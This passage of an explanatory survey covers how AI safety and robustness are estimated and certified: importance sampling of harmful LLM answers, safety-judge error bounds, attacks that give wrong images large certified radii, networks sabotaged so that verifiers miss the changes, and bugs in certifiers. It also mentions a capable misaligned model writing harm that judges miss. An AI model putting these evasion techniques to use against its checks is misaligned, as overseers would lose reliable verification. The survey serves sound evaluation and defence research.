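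Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm for a single query by importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal vectors to create an unsafe version and sample answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. An answer with a probability of 0.01% under the original and 20% under the unsafe version would count as 0.0005 of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

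The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. If the original model produces some kind of harm that the unsafe version hardly ever produces, most runs will miss it. The method also needs the model's weights.

These estimates can differ greatly between a prompt and its rewordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each question that generally kept its harmful meaning, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a close paraphrase. They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so the same questions probably appeared in both parts, which makes the test better evidence about new wordings than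 about new questions.

Other researchers estimate risk over many prompts. For a failure rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million trials to bring the standard error down to 1% of the rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports similar relative errors for rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with far fewer trials, by sampling more often from inputs where failures are common and then correcting for the oversampling.

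In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs in stages. Each stage keeps the worst prompts and samples more like them. If each keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of 0.1%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. But the prompts were artificial token sequences, and the results varied substantially with how the researchers generated them. They say their figures are for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

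To estimate how often a model will produce unsafe outputs in real use, developers need test prompts that resemble real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how developers can rerun a representative set of past conversations with a new model, measure how often it misbehaves, and repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. The second measurement is a direct check on the first, which most estimates lack. As with any plain sampling, very rare behaviour may not occur in the simulation at all.

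### What counts as unsafe?

All these bounds and estimates count outputs that some test flags as unsafe. For any test,

P(unsafe) ≤ P(flagged) + P(unsafe but not flagged).

An upper bound on flagged outputs therefore needs to be combined with a bound on what the test misses. The tightest error bound that Lamb and colleagues proved for a safety judge was 16.9%. Even with a perfect result for flagged outputs, the total would be about 17%, and it would hold only for outputs like those in the judge's calibration data.

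In C-SafeGen, the same guardrail filters the answers and measures their risk. An unsafe answer that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe therefore passes the filter and counts as safe in the certificate. Separate human labels on a sample of the final answers would reveal such mistakes.

False alarms affect lower bounds in the same way. Nazeri and colleagues' keyword test flagged as harmful an answer that lists nitroglycerin, under another name, as an ingredient of nitroglycerin. A search for flagged answers will find such mistakes as readily as answers that are really harmful. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised their toxicity classifier's flagging threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of provably risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318. The proofs at each threshold are valid for the definition of toxic text that the threshold sets.

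The rarer the behaviour, the more accurate the test has to be. Suppose a model never writes anything harmful, but a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. After 10,000 samples per question, about 63% of questions would have at least one flagged answer. Angell and colleagues found only 27.1% for Phi-4, so their judge must make this mistake less often on Phi-4's answers, but some of the harmful answers they counted could still be errors. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful answers that a judge fails to recognise.

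## How do certified systems still fail?

A system can fail even if its certificate is correct. The guarantee holds in practice only if the certified property is the one that matters, attackers make only the changes the proof assumes, the running program matches the network in the proof, and people use the result only for what it covers. Researchers have found failures at each of these points, and whether a safe network makes the whole aircraft safe is a separate question.

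### Stable but wrong

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the two descriptions agree only if the current prediction is right. In a deployed system nobody has the correct label, and an attacker may already have altered the image. If so, the nearest input with a different prediction could be the original image.

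An extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input. If it returns the same class 75% of the time, smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every image a certified radius of about 0.34. Measuring certified accuracy on a labelled test set would reveal this problem, but the radius of a single new image would not.

An attacker can alter an image so that a certified classifier gets it wrong and still certifies it with a large radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for such images in *Breaking certified defenses*, using smooth changes in lightness that are large in the l2 norm but hard to notice. The table shows the average certified radius for smoothed classifiers.

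| Images | Noise σ | Radius for unaltered images | Radius for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii than the answers for unaltered images at every noise level, so a user who trusted large radii more would have been misled. On ImageNet this did not hold at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation. They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified by bound propagation. At an l-infinity limit of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images received certified wrong answers, while only about 28% of the unaltered images received certified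 correct ones.

All these certificates are true. No image within the certified radius of the altered image gets a different prediction, but the original image lies outside that radius.

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) showed that much smaller alterations are enough. Its attacker knows the network's weights and changes only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier. In one example, an l2 change of 4 turned a correct answer with a certified radius of 0.40 into a wrong one with a radius of 1.23. The earlier method needed a change of about 13 on the same photograph. If a change of 4 were spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, each colour value would move by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

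At the lowest noise level, the new method changed the answers of a smoothed group of three networks on nearly all of 100 ImageNet photographs, while the earlier method did so on about 40%. Against the strongest defence tested, a classifier with a diffusion denoiser in front, it succeeded on 30% to 100% of photographs, depending on the size of the change. Some failed attempts still made the system abstain. When Vo and colleagues asked people which altered images looked more natural, 58% to 74% of the choices favoured the new method's. People compared these images only with the earlier method's, so the study doesn't show that anyone would mistake them for untouched photographs.

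A classifier could stop these attacks by refusing every input whose certified radius is smaller than the largest change an attacker could make, as the abstaining networks do. However, with σ = 1 and 10,000 votes, no certified radius can exceed 3.2, so a smoothed classifier that had to withstand changes of 4 would refuse every input.

### When the prediction ought to change

A certificate can also be harmful because it guarantees that the prediction stays the same. If the certified neighbourhood of a handwritten 3 contains images that people read as a 5, the certificate proves that the network wrongly labels those images as a 3.

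Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a network with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at an l-infinity limit of 0.4. They altered digits within that limit to look like other digits and asked people to label the results. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the program-altered images and 12% of the hand-altered ones. It mostly kept its original answers, as the certificates guarantee.

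The limit of 0.4 was too large for the task. A limit of 0.3 is better, but people still changed their labels for 21% to 26% of the images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already advised researchers to choose the limit carefully for this reason.

No single radius suits every change, because distance under a norm is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A radius large enough to include such harmless changes therefore also includes changes that should alter the answer.

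A distance that always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels could avoid this problem, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, we could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) states the assumptions under which stability implies correctness. Inputs with different correct labels must be at least 2ε apart, and the correct label must stay the same within ε of every natural input. Certified accuracy is then a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to ε, though the figure measured on a test set still has its usual margin of error. The MNIST digits break the second assumption at ε = 0.4, so the 87% isn't a lower bound on how often the network agrees with people under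 attack. The assumption is far more plausible for colour photographs at ε = 2/255. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear in harder tasks only once networks become robust to much larger changes.

### Changes outside the neighbourhood

Many changes that people barely notice are large in norm. Raising every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 0.1, about 26 steps, makes it somewhat brighter but moves it an l2 distance of about 39, while the certified radii discussed earlier for smoothed ImageNet classifiers only go up to 3. Rotating a photograph slightly also moves it far, because almost every pixel near an edge changes.

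Classifiers often fail on such changes. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, report that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Attacks can also be physical. Mangal and colleagues mention stickers that make a vehicle mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and patterned glasses that fool face recognition.

These changes can be certified because a few numbers describe each one. A brightness change needs only one, the amount added to every value. Li and colleagues adapt randomized smoothing to this by voting over copies with randomly changed brightness instead of noisy pixels. Adding one amount and then another is the same as adding their sum, so the earlier proof still works with brightness in place of distance. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 99% of the votes agree, the certificate covers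 every brightness change up to 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47. This corresponds to an l2 distance of about 180, but only in the direction of a brightness change. The certificate also assumes that no values are cut off at black or white.

Rotation is harder to certify because turning a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 20 doesn't give quite the same pixels as turning it by 30. Each turn requires estimating values between the old pixels. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles, bound how far any rotated image can be from the nearest sampled one, and certify a small l2 neighbourhood around each sample. If these neighbourhoods cover all the angles in between, the certificate holds for the whole range. The method certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports 50%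 for the same range on a simplified version of ImageNet.

*GSmooth* (2022) later gave the first certificates for several kinds of blur and for pixelation, although it certifies fewer images against these changes than against simpler ones.

Attackers can also combine changes. *CC-Cert* (2021) bounds the probability that a randomly chosen change alters a prediction, a weaker guarantee than covering the worst change. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 91% accuracy met the strictest bound on 62.4% of test images when contrast varied by up to 40%, and on 47.8% when brightness varied by up to 40%. It met the bound on none when both varied together. The network's accuracy in direct tests of the combined changes was also 0%, so the bound was not at fault.

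Certificates can cover some combined changes. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports certificates for smoothed classifiers on about 60% of test images under joint changes in contrast and brightness of similar size. But someone has to think of each combination and choose its range in advance. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same to a person" for all images. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool that network as well.

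### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to record the added 1. In the 64-bit format the result is 1. The order also matters, since subtracting the large number first gives 1 in both formats.

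A deployed network adds up thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. Because of rounding, a different order can give a different result. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish soundness for the theoretical network from soundness for the deployed one. A verifier can allow for rounding errors in its own calculations without proving anything about the network's results on another machine.

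To test this, they sabotaged an MNIST network by adding units that detect the arithmetic in use and change the network's answers in a particular environment. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy switched between the same two figures depending on whether a graphics processor handled one image at a time or ten.

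They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them detected the network that reacted to the number of images. None detected the sabotage when the deployed precision differed from the one the verifier used, or when the network reacted only to rare orders of addition. That last version never misbehaved in the eight environments tried. The verifiers that missed sabotaged networks included β-CROWN, a predecessor of the program that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

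A saboteur designed the networks in these results to turn a tiny rounding difference into a wrong answer, so the results don't show that ordinary networks behave so differently across machines. Without sabotage, such a difference should usually matter only if two scores are almost equal. Still, Szász and colleagues cite work showing that changing the order of addition can be enough to create an adversarial example. A company that downloads a network from a stranger also has good reason to worry about sabotage.

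Developers who control the hardware and software can keep rounding errors from invalidating a certificate. If the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network when it uses the same order and precision. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme results is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

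### Errors in the certifier

The program that issues certificates can contain ordinary mistakes. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the software that Leino and colleagues had released for their abstaining networks:

- It could compute far too small a Lipschitz constant when some of a network's weights were small.
- It certified any output in which all the scores were equal, at any radius.
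- Rounding could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with very tiny weights to zero.

To demonstrate the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and rescaled two of its layers in opposite directions, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so at most 13.18% of the images were robust. A network that Leino and colleagues had trained for robustness reached a certified accuracy of 63% at the same radius, so comparing the two certified accuracies would make the less robust network look better.

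Even without bugs, the software could overstate the radius because it estimated each layer's norm by power iteration. This method applies the layer to a vector repeatedly until it finds the direction that the layer stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues built and proved correct approaches the norm from above and uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

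Certified accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points lower than the original software reported for the same three networks. The main drawback is that the constants are slow to compute, but the developer only has to do this once. The proof assumes two standard facts about matrices and covers only simple networks of fully connected ReLU layers. It also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the problem that Szász and colleagues found remains.

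Checking that code correctly implements a theorem doesn't catch errors in the theorem. In Cheng and colleagues' defence for language models, the theorem and the program contained the same wrong threshold. A program verifier would catch such an error only if it also checked the theorem, starting from the definition of robustness.

### What a certificate gives away

An attacker can use an image's certificate to narrow the search for adversarial examples, because the certificate rules out a region around the image. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that skips such regions. Once the attack finds a misclassified image, the certificate for that image shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original while the image stays misclassified.

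On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack needed a median change of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best standard attack, and its search took about a quarter of the time. It found the smallest change for 87% of the images it could attack. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for the standard one. The ImageNet medians therefore cover different images, and part of the gap may come from the new attack failing on harder ones.

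None of these attacks broke a certificate, since every change was larger than the certified radius. But smaller changes are harder to detect, so publishing the radius can make a system less secure.

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. Hiding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate it. They left tests of this defence to future work. It seems most useful against attackers who don't have the weights, since those who do can compute the certificates themselves. A system that refuses uncertified inputs also reveals, each time it answers, that the radius is above the threshold.

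### Is a narrow guarantee worth having?

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certification may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They warn that readers who see the words "certified" and "guaranteed" may conclude that a model is safe from attack, and so neglect other protections. They offer no survey of how users read certificates, but they call for such research and point to studies of how people's expectations of privacy shape their habits.

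Mangal and colleagues defend certification as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can edit an image freely can also make tiny changes, so a network that fails on tiny changes can't be secure. A certificate holds against every attack within its limits, including future ones, while a defence that has only withstood known attacks fails once someone invents a better one. They add that techniques for certifying small neighbourhoods have helped researchers certify networks against rotations and other changes. But they acknowledge that the research's practical impact is unclear and that few developers had adopted certified defences.

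The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than they first appear to. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees the prediction won't change if the attacker is limited to the certified radius. Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified input isn't an adversarial example, but only for an attacker with that limit. Usually nothing enforces the limit. Someone who uploads an image to a website can change it as much as they like. Vo and colleagues' altered photographs show that a person checking the images might not notice changes well beyond the radius.

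Certification still seems worthwhile as one layer of protection, because it rules out a real class of attacks. Its further value depends on which failures developers can fix. Programming errors have good remedies, as do hardware-related failures when the hardware is known. Developers can also use human labels to detect a radius that is too large for the task, and special certificates to cover rotation or changes in lighting. But no remedy covers every change that preserves meaning, and a proof of stability can't show that the original answer was right.

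More precise wording can prevent some of the misuse. "Certified robust" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. For the standard CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition, a fuller statement would be that, with this set of weights and assuming exact arithmetic, 66.0% of test images have a correct prediction that no change of up to 2/255 per value can alter. Readers can see from this that the guarantee doesn't cover rotated photographs.
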